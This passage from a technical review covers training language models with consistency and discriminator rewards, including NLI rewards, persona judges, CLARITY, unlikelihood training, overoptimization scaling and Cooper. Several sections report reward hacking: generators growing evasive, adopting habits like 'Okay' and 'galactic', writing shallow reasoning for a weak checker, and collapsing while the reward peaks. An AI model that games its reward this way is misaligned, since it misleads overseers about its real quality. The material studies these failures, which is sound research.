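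They conclude that further rounds remove the influence of a poor starting model exponentially fast, because the term with $\kappa_0$ shrinks in every round. The bound gives this conclusion less support than it seems to, because the minimum $m$ covers all rounds, including the start. $\kappa_0$ can therefore never exceed $1/m$, and the shrinking term was never the larger of the bound's two terms. A diffuse starting model still weakens the guarantee through $m$, however many rounds follow.

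For long responses, $m$ is tiny. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a total probability of about $7 \times 10^{-10}$. Even with $\gamma\delta = 1$ and the hidden factors ignored, the bound would need over a billion samples per round to be informative. The theorem also doesn't cover a model prompted to write a verdict on its own answer, since the verdict can disagree with the answer's probability. Experiments are needed to determine how faithful such verdicts are.

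Any guarantee that a method favours correct answers must rest on an assumption about correctness. Zhang and colleagues offer one for their method, CoVo, which uses the steps of each sampled solution as well as its final answer. At each step, CoVo checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to that solution's final answer than to the answers other samples reached. A solution receives a higher reward if its steps favour its own answer early and consistently. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, an average of 82 per cent of the steps in correct solutions favoured the solution's own answer, against 24 per cent in incorrect ones.

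Unlike a vote, such a reward can rank a minority answer first. Zhang and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount is at most of order $1/p_0$, where $p_0$ is the initial probability of the answer that CoVo ranks first. The bound is a hundred times larger for an answer that starts at 0.0025 than for one that starts at 0.25. The proof assumes that the reward rarely scores a wrong solution as right. In the planet example, the steps that lead to Saturn would have to support Saturn more consistently than the steps that lead to Jupiter support Jupiter, and keep doing so as training changes the model that measures the support.

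## Experiments with a fixed discriminator

If the average score from a fixed discriminator rises during training, the generator has changed, but experimenters need other measurements to tell whether it has improved. In theory, obvious contradictions disappear first, and vague answers and undetected errors then become more common if training continues. Experiments on dialogue, summaries and exam questions show parts of this pattern.

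### A contradiction reward on its own

Song and colleagues ran an early test on Persona-Chat, a collection of about 11,000 conversations in which crowdworkers played characters described by a few facts. They first trained a small recurrent network, a design that large language models have since replaced, to imitate human replies. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, using a reward for each reply of 0.6 times the NLI reward plus 0.4 times the score for sounding human. Both scorers needed complete replies, so to judge a single word the system finished the partial reply in five different ways and averaged the rewards.

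To separate the effects of the two rewards, they also trained the generator with only one of them.

| Rewards used | Contradictions | Entailments | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.08% | 13.23% | 34.5 | 823 |
| Sounding human | 11.32% | 14.01% | 32.3 | 1,078 |
| NLI | 7.19% | 17.13% | 41.3 | 517 |
| Both | 5.56% | 19.07% | 29.9 | 1,275 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts human replies. A perplexity of 30 is like choosing among 30 equally likely words at each step. Diversity is the number of different word pairs per 10,000 in the generated text.

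The NLI reward alone cut contradictions by two-fifths, but it also cut diversity by more than a third and made the model worse at predicting human replies. Song and colleagues included ordinary updates on human replies to keep training stable, but these apparently did not prevent either loss. Adding the naturalness reward more than reversed both.

Adding the naturalness reward to the NLI reward reduced contradictions further, although the naturalness reward alone did little to reduce them. This may be because NLI classifiers are trained on fluent sentences and classify them more reliably than odd ones. Because the naturalness scorer was updated during training, only the run with the NLI reward alone tests a fixed discriminator in isolation.

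The contradiction rates come from a third NLI model that took no part in training. This helps guard against mistaking a generator that has merely learned the quirks of its rewarding classifier for one that contradicts itself less. The protection is partial because Song and colleagues assessed both classifiers on the same dataset of labelled dialogue pairs, and models that learn from the same data tend to share mistakes. The accuracy of the rewarding classifier mattered surprisingly little. Using one with 81 per cent accuracy instead of 89 still reduced contradictions to 5.93 per cent.

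The counting rule may also understate the contradiction rate, because a reply counts as an entailment if it agrees with any persona fact, even if it contradicts another. Suppose the character with the Honda and the cat says, "Tom is my cat, and he hates that I've never owned a car." This reply would count only as an entailment.

Human judges did not confirm the improvement in consistency. They labelled most sampled replies neutral towards the persona, and the differences between systems were not statistically significant. Song and colleagues therefore used the human ratings to check the evaluating model, and found fairly good agreement. Five judges also rated general quality on a scale from 0 to 2. They gave the full system an average of 1.20 and the best competing system, a Transformer without a consistency reward, 1.12.

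### Fewer errors in shorter summaries

Summaries allow a stricter test than small talk because a human rater can check every claim against the article. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, trained T5 language models to write one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. The discriminator was an NLI classifier with 11 billion parameters. It took the article as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis, and the reward combined its verdict with a KL penalty:

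$$r = (1-\alpha)\log P(\text{entailment}) - \alpha\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the summariser after ordinary supervised training. Because the reward is a logarithm, the KL-regularised optimum multiplies each summary's reference probability by $P(\text{entailment})$ raised to the power $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, then rescales. This power is 4 at $\alpha = 0.2$ and 9 at $\alpha = 0.1$. If two summaries start out equally likely and have entailment probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the better-supported one becomes about 10 times as likely as the other at $\alpha = 0.2$ and about 200 times at $\alpha = 0.1$.

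Roit and colleagues compared both settings with the supervised model, using the largest T5, which also has 11 billion parameters. The two runs differed in sampling temperature as well as $\alpha$.

| | Supervised | $\alpha = 0.2$ | $\alpha = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed, by the NLI classifier | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| Supported by the article, by human raters | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| Salient, by human raters | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
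| Concise, by human raters | 35.0% | 45.3% | 61.0% |
| Word overlap with the reference summary (ROUGE-1) | 45.3 | 44.8 | 41.8 |
| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |

With the weaker penalty, consistency rose by 31 points as measured by the discriminator and by 29 points as judged by human readers. This close agreement is good evidence that a fixed consistency reward can produce a real gain.

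The summaries may well have improved, even though they shared fewer words with the reference summaries, which is usually a sign of lower quality. The references are unreliable because each is the opening sentence of a BBC article, and it often contains facts missing from the rest of the article, which is all the model sees. Human raters judged only 23.6 per cent of the references fully supported. The ratings for salience and conciseness also point to an improvement.

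Roit and colleagues also tried the simplest way to use the classifier, which was to delete unsupported examples from the training data and repeat the supervised training. This raised the summaries' score from the classifier to 74.5 per cent, but human raters found only 31.3 per cent of the summaries supported, a gain within the margin of error. Reinforcement learning with the same classifier gave better results.

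### The errors that remain

The human and automatic figures also show how the remaining errors changed. Before training, the classifier rejected 36 per cent of summaries and human raters rejected 73 per cent, so the classifier caught at most half of the summaries that the raters found faulty. After training with the weaker penalty, the classifier rejected 5 per cent and the raters 43 per cent, so it caught at most about one in eight. These shares are rough because the ratings cover only 100 articles, but they fit the theory that training removes the errors the discriminator detects and leaves many of those it misses.

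Roit and colleagues examined 39 summaries that most raters had rejected. In 28 of them, the fault was a small unsupported addition such as a name, a number or a job title. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, although the article never gave his role. He had been an ambassador, so the classifier may have relied on facts from its training rather than on the article. Only five of the 39 summaries contradicted their article, so for an ordinary reader contradiction was a minor problem compared with unsupported detail.

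Of 60 cases examined in which the classifier's verdict on a summary flipped during training, usually from unsupported to supported, 27 dropped a detail and 13 replaced one with something broader. For example, one summary first said that two astronauts had "landed in Florida" and later that they had "returned to Earth". Another, about two arrests, no longer mentioned that the suspected crime was manslaughter.

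These omissions resemble the evasive answers that the theory predicts, but they did limited harm here. A one-sentence summary has to leave out nearly everything, and it can omit a place name and still convey the main point. The same omission can make a reply to a direct question useless, as when a user asks where the astronauts landed and the model answers, "they returned to Earth."

Evasion went much further in a smaller model. With the same settings, the 220-million-parameter T5 learned to write summaries about half as long as the references, while the two larger models barely changed their length. Roit and colleagues suggest two explanations. A larger generator may be better able to satisfy the classifier while still writing a good summary. A larger reference model may also assign lower probability to uninformative summaries, so the KL penalty discourages them more.

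### Judging simulated people

NLI classifiers need labelled examples of the kind of contradiction they are meant to detect. A general language model can instead judge from a written instruction, which makes the method easier to apply to new settings. Abdulhai and colleagues used such a judge on simulated people, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct playing a chat partner, a student with a fixed learning style, or a patient talking to a therapist. Patients played by a model without further training tend to recover implausibly fast, sometimes within a few turns.

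The discriminator was the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. It marked each line as consistent or inconsistent with the persona, and a conversation's score was the share of consistent lines. Training started with supervised fine-tuning on about 39,000 lines written by three language models, then continued with PPO or KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation). KTO learns from a fixed set of outputs labelled desirable or undesirable, so it does not sample new lines as the generator changes.

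| | Chat partner | Student | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.619 | 0.824 | 0.657 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.980 | 0.826 | 0.561 |
| KTO | 0.968 | 0.585 | 0.339 |
| PPO | 0.981 | 0.994 | 0.904 |

PPO scored highest on every task, with relative gains over the original model of 58.5, 20.6 and 37.6 per cent. For the chat partner, the share of consistent lines rose by 36 percentage points.

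Almost none of that 36-point rise came from reinforcement learning, because supervised fine-tuning had already raised the score to 0.980. Some of the training conversations came from Mistral-7B-Instruct, which scored 0.955 as a chat partner, so imitation alone may explain the result. The student and patient results are better evidence that PPO helps. Supervised fine-tuning barely changed the student's score and lowered the patient's, and PPO then raised them by 0.17 and 0.34, respectively.

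KTO scored below the original model on both of these tasks. It used the same judge's scores as PPO, rounded to yes or no, so the difference between their results suggests that scoring fresh samples matters. But KTO and PPO also have different objectives, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

Longer conversations give a character more chances to drift. After PPO, the student's consistency score stayed near 0.99 at every length from 10 to 60 lines, while the patient's fell from 0.953 to 0.877. The patient's scores were still far better than with the original model, where they fell from 0.738 to 0.571, but the decline does not support the claim by Abdulhai and colleagues that consistency after PPO holds steady or improves as conversations grow.

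### How far to trust the judge

All the scores in the table come from the same judge and the same question that supplied the reward for PPO. The scores could therefore have risen just because the generator learned phrasing that this judge rates highly. Song and colleagues avoided this problem by evaluating with a different classifier. Abdulhai and colleagues also collected human ratings of ten items per task from the trained models and report that these support the improvement, but the sample is too small to establish how large the improvement is.

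The case for the judge rests on its agreement with human raters, but the published figures for that agreement conflict. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. In the text, it averages 0.400 between the judge and the raters and 0.063 among the raters, while the tables give 0.552 and 0.303. The raw agreement rates also differ, at 76.7 and 69.2 per cent in the text and 80.0 and 72.9 per cent in the tables.

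In both versions, the judge agrees with people more than people agree with one another, so the argument for using it still holds. But people also often disagree about what is consistent. A score of 0.98 therefore means that the generator's output fits the persona as this judge interprets it, and another careful reader could score the same conversation quite differently.

A more basic problem is that people change their minds for good reasons. One simulated patient, Henry, is a construction manager who hides his feelings behind jokes and thinks discussing them wastes time. He spends several turns dismissing the therapist's questions, then admits he is afraid people will find out he is "not as put together as I pretend to be". A therapist would probably call this progress, but the judge marked the line inconsistent because, according to his persona, Henry doesn't open up.

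The judge received each line without the surrounding conversation, so it could not distinguish a gradual, well-motivated change from a sudden lapse. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalise justified shifts. Giving the judge the conversation would help only if its instructions also allowed a character to develop.

A reward based only on agreement with earlier lines, though perhaps more flexible than one based on the persona, would teach the model to stay out of character once it had slipped. In long conversations, the persona scores of the untrained Llama and Mistral models fell while their agreement with their own earlier lines rose. Abdulhai and colleagues suspect that once a character has drifted, its new lines agree with the drifted ones. For example, a patient who recovers in the third turn and stays cheerful for the next fifty contradicts itself only once or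 twice.

They also checked whether training had damaged other abilities. On AlpacaEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions, the trained model's length-adjusted win rate was 22.5 per cent, against 22.9 per cent for the original, so its general ability seems intact. A rigid consistency reward might be expected to make the simulated patients less adaptive and informative. GPT-4o-mini gave the trained patients only 40 per cent for adaptivity and 35 per cent for informativeness, but without ratings of the original model, it is impossible to tell whether training lowered these scores.

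### Consistent reasoning and wrong answers

Exam questions have known answers, so researchers can use them to test whether a model becomes more accurate as it becomes more consistent. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *CLARITY*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on multiple-choice questions in law and medicine. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only the final answer, raised accuracy on legal questions but also raised the share of responses with logical fallacies from 7 to 31 per cent. In many of these responses, the model argued for one option and then chose another.

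Their remedy adds a consistency reward from a frozen model of the same size. This checker reads the reasoning without the final answer and lists the options the reasoning endorses. The response is penalised if the list differs from the final answer or if the checker finds no clear verdicts. The checker needs no legal or medical knowledge, since it only has to recognise statements such as "option B is invalid". The reward for a correct final answer remains, so the generator still learns from an answer key.

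The full method also splits easy training questions into separate true-or-false statements and recombines them into harder questions. The averages over law and medicine show what each part of the method adds.

| Training | Consistent | Correct answer | Correct and consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | 39.4% | 35.5% |
| Answer reward only | 75.3% | 61.1% | 51.4% |
| With consistency reward | 91.6% | 59.3% | 56.0% |
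| With consistency reward and rearranged questions | 91.8% | 61.3% | 58.9% |

A different, larger model, DeepSeek-V3, measured consistency, so the improvement doesn't depend on the checker's verdicts. Accuracy hardly changed. With the consistency reward alone, slightly fewer answers were correct, and the full method only matched the accuracy of ordinary training. The 7.5-point improvement that Lin and colleagues emphasise is in answers that are both correct and consistent.

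The counts for the 2,114 legal questions in the validation set show where the extra consistency went.

| | Answer reward only | Full method |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and consistent | 951 | 1,150 |
| Correct but inconsistent | 285 | 42 |
| Wrong but consistent | 513 | 840 |
| Wrong and inconsistent | 365 | 82 |

The largest increase is in wrong answers with consistent reasoning, which rise from 24 to 40 per cent of all responses. Training against contradictions made them a less informative warning sign, because many reasoning errors that used to show up as contradictions no longer do. Among responses whose reasoning matches the answer, 65 per cent are correct after ordinary training, but only 58 per cent are correct after the full method.

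The training still has some use, because an expert can correct a wrong answer more easily when its argument is clear than when the argument supports a different answer. One qualified expert in each field rated a small sample of 50 responses on a five-point scale, and the average scores for correctness and professionalism both rose slightly, from 3.3 to 3.5.

### What a weak checker rewards

Lin and colleagues also show how the same reward fails with a less capable checker. Measured against DeepSeek-V3's verdicts, the 7-billion-parameter checker detected 94 per cent of inconsistencies, the 1.5-billion-parameter version 40 per cent, and the 0.5-billion-parameter version 21 per cent. When the 1.5-billion-parameter version supplied the reward, the generator wrote simpler and more superficial reasoning, which that checker could follow more easily.

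Even with the better checker, the generator needed preliminary training. Before introducing the consistency reward, Lin and colleagues trained it on 500 questions to discuss each option separately, whether or not it reached the right answer. This made the generator's verdicts easy to find. In a run that skipped this stage, responses became much shorter, and the generator increasingly gave a general justification without going through the options, even when the question called for detailed analysis.

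The short responses are a form of evasion, like the vaguer summaries. In the full method, general justifications also became more common once the reward for discussing each option ended, but then levelled off. Starting from text that the discriminator can judge well therefore seems to matter, as it did when Song and colleagues added a reward for sounding human.

### Lowering the probability of known contradictions

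Reinforcement learning is not the only way to use contradiction labels. If a dataset already marks certain replies as contradictory, training can lower their probability directly. Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, add the following loss for each contradictory reply $y$ to a conversation $x$:

$$L_{\text{UL}} = -\sum_{t}\log\big(1 - p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big).$$

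Here $p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the model's probability for the reply's next token, given the conversation and the reply so far. A token with probability 0.95 adds 3.0 to the loss, while one with probability 0.01 adds only 0.01, so training concentrates on contradictions the model is likely to produce. Ordinary training on good replies continues alongside, which keeps the model fluent.

The method addresses a weakness of imitation, which had left the model more likely to produce contradictions than neutral sentences. Before this training, its perplexity was 12.5 on contradictory sentences and 36.7 on neutral ones. A contradiction often repeats most of the words of the sentence it contradicts, and the model had learned to favour such repetition. After the training, its perplexity was 248.9 on contradictions and 39.4 on neutral sentences. Given one of each, the model preferred the neutral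 sentence 78 per cent of the time, up from 18 per cent. Its perplexity on ordinary dialogue rose only from 11.4 to 11.9.

The model learned to respond to what a speaker had already said, not just to avoid certain phrases. Training made "I love running" much less likely and "I despise running" more likely after a speaker had said that they didn't like running, and had the opposite effect after a speaker had said that they did. The gains were smaller when the context was a full conversation. In that setting, the model preferred a neutral reply to a contradictory one 69.8 per cent of the time, up from 36.8 per cent.

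Li and colleagues tested the model on sentences from a dataset and did not measure how often it contradicts itself in replies it writes freely. Unlikelihood training differs from reinforcement learning mainly in its use of a fixed dataset. Its targets stay the same however the generator changes, and it has no discriminator that the generator could learn to exploit. Because the targets are fixed, the loss also doesn't penalize the generator if it starts to contradict itself in a way that the dataset doesn't include.

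Li, Kong and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Contradictions in Dialogue Based on Contrastive Learning*, argue that reinforcement learning can make a chatbot's language less human and that labelled contradictions cover too few situations. They keep a fixed NLI classifier but use it to reward contradictions instead of penalising them. The reward trains a small added network to distort the chatbot's internal representation of a conversation so that the chatbot contradicts itself. The chatbot then learns to associate the correct reply with the original representation rather than the distorted one. The policy gradient therefore acts on the small network and not directly on the chatbot's wording.

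The method lowered the contradiction rate from 42.2 to 34.9 per cent on conversations chosen because they tend to provoke contradictions. A competing system that used reinforcement learning for consistency reached 40.1 per cent. Human annotators also compared 50 conversations with those of the original chatbot, and the new method won 25 per cent of the comparisons, lost 9 per cent and tied the rest. These results come from a 400-million-parameter chatbot, and the method left most of the contradictions in place.

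### Where reward and quality part

None of the experiments with a consistency reward tracks quality from the start of training to well past its peak. The clearest evidence of when quality starts to fall comes from work on general preference models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton replaced human judges with a large "gold" reward model, which labelled pairs of outputs. They trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, then trained a generator against a proxy and scored its outputs with the gold model. Because the gold model defined quality in this setting, they could measure the loss of quality at any point without hiring annotators.

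For reinforcement learning, a simple curve fitted the gold score:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

The distance $d$ measures how far the generator has moved from its starting point, and $a$ and $b$ are constants estimated from the data. Quality peaks where the derivative $a - b\log d - b$ is zero, at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. With invented values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the peak is at $d = 4.5$, a KL divergence of about 20, and quality is back at its starting level at $d = 12.2$, a divergence of about 148. One cannot tell from the proxy's score that quality has begun to fall.

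The curve suggests caution about experiments whose last result is their best. In the work of Roit and colleagues, human ratings were still rising at the weakest penalty that raters assessed. A weaker penalty or longer training might have taken the run past the peak, but there is no way to tell without ratings at those settings.

Baldo and colleagues observed the turn in October 2026 with a much more recent generator, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. They trained it on two tasks, replying to patients as a counsellor and writing short stories. A fixed preference model supplied the reward for each task, and the one for counselling had been trained on the preferences of clinical psychologists. Outside benchmarks served as the oracle, with MindEval used for counselling and EQ-Bench for creative writing.

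In both tasks, the reward kept rising over 200 training steps while the benchmark score rose and then fell. The fall came from obvious habits in the generator's writing. By the end, about 60 per cent of the counselling replies opened with "Okay", up from almost none, and nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The habits also spread to the generator's private reasoning, which the reward model did not score. The share of reasoning texts that mentioned the online forum that the story prompts came from rose from 1 to 59 per cent.

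A contradiction detector would have missed all of these habits. A counsellor can begin every reply with "Okay" without contradicting anything, and a story about a galactic empire can be coherent. Some of these habits are also harmless in a single reply and become a fault only when they appear everywhere, so a discriminator that scores one reply at a time can hardly detect them.

### Penalties that evolve during training

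The remedy that Baldo and colleagues propose leaves the preference model fixed and adds penalties as problems appear. Every five training steps, a separate language model reads 32 recent replies along with their scores. It looks for habits that the preference model seems to encourage, and describes at most one new habit to penalise. A smaller judge then checks every reply for the habits on the current list. The reward becomes

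$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda\sum_{j} h_j(x,y),$$

where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the preference model's score, $h_j$ is 1 if the reply shows habit $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. A reply that scores 1.4 but shows two listed habits receives 0.4. When none of the sampled replies shows a habit any longer, its penalty leaves the list. The total reward therefore changes during training, even though the preference model doesn't.

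| | Counselling: reward-model score | Counselling: best and final benchmark | Stories: reward-model score | Stories: best and final benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference model only | 1.00 | 3.69, 3.37 | 12.19 | 58.9, 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 0.92 | 3.92, 3.80 | 10.93 | 62.1, 60.5 |

The generator trained with penalties received lower rewards from the preference model but scored higher on both benchmarks. Its final scores were above the best scores of the generator trained without penalties, so adding penalties helped more than stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have. The penalties delayed and reduced the decline in scores but did not prevent it, since scores still fell slightly after their peak.

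The penalties work only after a habit has become visible. Until a penalty for it took effect, the share of replies that opened with "Okay" grew just as it had without penalties. In principle, the approach would carry over to a consistency reward. If a travel assistant began to answer every question with "that can vary", a model reading a sample of replies should notice. Missed contradictions would be harder to catch, because they look like ordinary good answers and may not share any wording.

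Baldo and colleagues tested two other possible remedies. In one, the generator held conversations of up to four replies with a simulated patient, so that the preference model received the earlier replies and could penalize repetition. The benchmark score still rose and then fell. In the other, they used the discovered habits to correct the preference model. They built about 15,000 new pairs, each with a good reply free of the listed habits and a reply that showed at least one, and added them to the original 30,000 training examples.

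The corrected model was about as accurate as the old one on held-out human preferences (78.6 per cent against 78.5). When a new generator trained against it, the benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing, and the generator developed mostly new habits.

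## Experiments with a discriminator that is retrained

Baldo and colleagues corrected their preference model between two runs, but the next generator developed new habits that the corrected model also overrated. Retraining the discriminator during a run should work better, because each new habit soon appears in the text the discriminator learns from. The idea dates from 2016, and its early results were mixed at best. Recent systems are much more stable, but they also give the discriminator labels from outside the loop, so it takes some care to tell whether the retraining or the labels helped. None of these systems retrains a contradiction detector, so the evidence for doing so is indirect.

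### SeqGAN and the pace of the two models

In a GAN for images, the discriminator's gradient shows how to adjust each pixel slightly, but words are discrete and can't be adjusted this way. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) avoided the problem by treating the discriminator's output as a reward and training the generator by policy gradient. Its discriminator is a small network that estimates how likely a finished text is to be real. To reward individual words, the system averages the scores of several completions of the text, as Song and colleagues later did.

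The main test of SeqGAN used an artificial language. A network with random weights generated 10,000 sequences of 20 tokens, which stood in for human text. The same network can compute the probability of any sequence, so it also gave an exact measure of quality. On this measure, where lower is better, random tokens scored 10.31. A generator with ordinary likelihood training, which learns to predict the next token of real text, scored 9.04, and SeqGAN scored 8.74. In a separate test, 70 experts on Chinese poetry judged 54 per cent of SeqGAN's poems to be human work, compared with 42 per cent of the poems from likelihood training and 60 per cent of the real ones.

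Training was stable when the discriminator learned from new samples after every round of generator training. When the generator took many steps between discriminator updates, it improved quickly at first, but the discriminator's scores became misleading because it had not learned from the generator's newer samples. These results fit the theory of unequal learning rates, which requires the discriminator to adapt faster than the generator.

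### A chatbot that loses its way

*Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2017) applied the same design to conversation. The discriminator receives a reply and the conversation before it, and estimates the probability that a person wrote the reply. It gets five updates for each update of the generator, so it is unlikely to lag behind changes in the generator's output.

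This arrangement had the opposite problem. After a few hours of training, the chatbot's perplexity on human replies rose sharply, even though it had started from a competent model. Li and colleagues explain that if the chatbot happens to get worse for a few batches, a strong discriminator recognises all its replies as machine-written and gives them low scores. The chatbot then learns that its replies are bad but not what a good one looks like, and it has almost no chance of producing one by accident.

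To fix this, they alternated the adversarial updates with ordinary training on human replies, as Song and colleagues later did for their persona chatbot. The generator then learns from the human text directly as well as through the discriminator's scores.

With this addition the method worked fairly well. Crowdworkers compared 200 of the adversarial chatbot's replies with those of a strong earlier system. They preferred the adversarial chatbot in 62 per cent of cases and the earlier system in 18 per cent. For three-turn conversations the figures were 72 and 10 per cent.

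A separately trained evaluator was harder to fool. It classified 9.8 per cent of the best adversarial model's replies as human, against 4.9 per cent for the ordinary model when that model always chose its most likely next word. A perfect imitation would score 50 per cent. Sampling words at random from the ordinary model raised its score to 37 per cent, but some of those replies were incoherent or ungrammatical, so a higher score does not necessarily mean better replies.

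Li and colleagues also wanted to prevent replies that contradict themselves, such as one in which the chatbot says it both dislikes and likes oranges. They penalised repeated content words as the chatbot wrote, and they credit this rule, not the discriminator, with dramatically reducing such contradictions. The rule would miss "I'm allergic to oranges, and I eat citrus fruit every morning", which repeats no content word.

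### Quality without variety

In *Language GANs Falling Short*, Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) questioned whether adversarial training had improved text generators at all. SeqGAN's oracle measures only quality, so a generator that always writes the same highly probable sequence gets an excellent score. Lowering the sampling temperature makes likely words even more likely, which moves any model in that direction without further training. Caccia and colleagues compared likelihood training at several temperatures with SeqGAN and LeakGAN, a later adversarial system.

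| Generator | Oracle score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| Likelihood training, temperature 1 | 9.40 |
| Likelihood training, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Likelihood training, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

The generator with the best score writes almost the same sequence every time. Caccia and colleagues therefore measured both quality and diversity, running each model at a range of temperatures. At every level of diversity, models trained by likelihood had better quality than the adversarial systems trained by reinforcement learning, on both the artificial language and news text. On news, for example, text from the likelihood-trained model at temperature 0.8 overlapped more with real articles than LeakGAN's did (0.32 against 0.27), and its sentences overlapped less with one another (0.41 against 0.51).

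The comparison was generous to adversarial training, because Caccia and colleagues built their own adversarial generator from the best published ideas and tried 300 configurations, six times as many as for likelihood training. The best configurations had small learning rates and long preliminary training on real text, so adversarial training had probably changed them least. The variety of the generated text dropped sharply as soon as the adversarial phase began. Most official implementations of other systems were also prone to extreme mode collapse.

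These generators were small recurrent networks, so the result may not hold for modern language models. But the objection also applies to consistency rewards. A model that keeps to its most probable answers will contradict itself less from one sample to the next, and at temperature zero its repeated answers are identical. An experiment on whether training reduces contradictions between samples should therefore include the original model at a lower temperature as a baseline.

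### A fluency score with a loophole

*Keep it Simple* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) used a retrained discriminator for a narrower purpose. It trained GPT-2, an early language model, to rewrite news paragraphs in simpler English. The reward is the product of scores for simplicity, fluency and how much of the original content the rewrite keeps.

Laban and colleagues initially measured fluency by the probability that a fixed language model assigns to the rewritten paragraph. A generator can learn to exploit the flaws of a fixed score, for instance by altering capitalisation. They therefore kept the score but added a classifier that learns to separate original paragraphs from generated ones. Both kinds of paragraph go into a buffer. Once the buffer holds 2,000 samples, the classifier trains on 90 per cent of them for five passes, and the version that does best on the remaining 10 per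 cent becomes the new discriminator.

The finished system was useful to readers. In a study with 244 submissions, people took an average of 143 seconds to answer questions correctly about a simplified text, compared with 174 seconds for the original. Part of the gain came about because the simplified texts were shorter, and after adjusting for length the speed-up was about 6 per cent.

It is unclear how much the retrained discriminator contributed, because the experiment without a fluency reward removed both fluency scores at once. The generator trained in that experiment wrote fragments such as "captured by. The rover." This shows that the reward had to include some measure of fluency, but not that the measure had to adapt.

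The classifier also could not detect contradictions with the source, because it read only the rewritten paragraph. Laban and colleagues handled factual errors with a fixed rule that cancelled the reward if the rewritten paragraph named a person, place or other entity absent from the original. A paragraph that swapped two people's jobs would pass this test, and the trained model still wrote false simplifications.

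### Cooper

Cooper, the mathematics system of Hong and colleagues, provides the clearest comparison between a fixed and a retrained discriminator. Its discriminator has 1.5 billion parameters and reads a question, the reference answer and the generator's solution. Before reinforcement learning, Hong and colleagues trained it on 58,700 solutions by 11 language models. They kept only solutions that a rule-based program called Math-Verify and a language model judge had labelled the same way.

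In each training step, the generator writes 16 solutions to each question and takes a GRPO update. The discriminator then trains as described earlier, on a correct solution and a version that an assistant model has spoiled.

Math-Verify identifies the correct solution by comparing final answers with the reference answer. On a benchmark, 96 per cent of the solutions it accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63 per cent of the correct ones. When it rejects a correct solution, the cause is often an unusual format that it can't parse. Math-Verify suits this purpose because rejecting a correct solution only loses a training example, whereas accepting a wrong one would teach the discriminator an error.

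Math-Verify must also reject the spoiled version; otherwise, the assistant tries again. The system skips any question for which it finds no valid pair. The check on incorrect solutions is weaker than the check on correct ones, since 28 per cent of the benchmark solutions that Math-Verify rejected were correct. That share should be much lower among deliberately spoiled solutions.

Hong and colleagues trained two small generators and measured their average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

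| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Fixed discriminator | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Retrained discriminator | 58.0% | 42.7% |
| Math-Verify alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |

Hong and colleagues give an average of 38.9 per cent for Qwen with the fixed discriminator, but their five benchmark scores average 29.2 per cent, so the collapse was worse than they report.

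During training with the fixed discriminator, accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark reached 58 per cent, then fell below 52 per cent around step 120 while the reward jumped to nearly 1, its maximum. With the retrained discriminator, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept improving.

The discriminator's accuracy on a fixed benchmark of solutions stayed near 89.7 per cent throughout retraining. This showed no sign of evaluator drift, but it also did not indicate which discriminator a generator could exploit. Baldo and colleagues similarly found that their corrected preference model scored about the same as the old one on human preferences. Accuracy on an ordinary test set seems to be a poor guide to how reliable a discriminator will be as a reward.

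It is less obvious why the retraining worked, since the generator's exploits are never used as incorrect examples. It probably worked because both solutions in a pair share the generator's current style and differ mainly in the answer. If the generator starts using a phrase that raises its score, the phrase soon appears in both correct and spoiled solutions, and the discriminator learns to ignore it.

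### Could contradictions get the same labels?

Open conversation usually lacks the reference answers and checking programs on which Cooper depends, a limitation that Hong and colleagues acknowledge. For some contradictions, however, both are available. If a hotel keeps its breakfast hours in a database, a program can extract the times from a chatbot's reply and compare them with the database. It would catch the invitation to breakfast at half past ten that the detector missed in the earlier example. Like Math-Verify, the program would probably be right about the replies it could parse but unable to parse many others. A program could also check pairs of related questions, such as whether the cup is left of the plate and whether the plate is right of the cup, if the answers have a fixed form.

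Inserting a contradiction into a reply is easier than making sure a reply contains none. No simple program can confirm that a free-form reply agrees with everything a speaker has said, and a single missed conflict would mean that a contradictory reply is labeled as the consistent one in a pair.

### A verifier that learns by reinforcement

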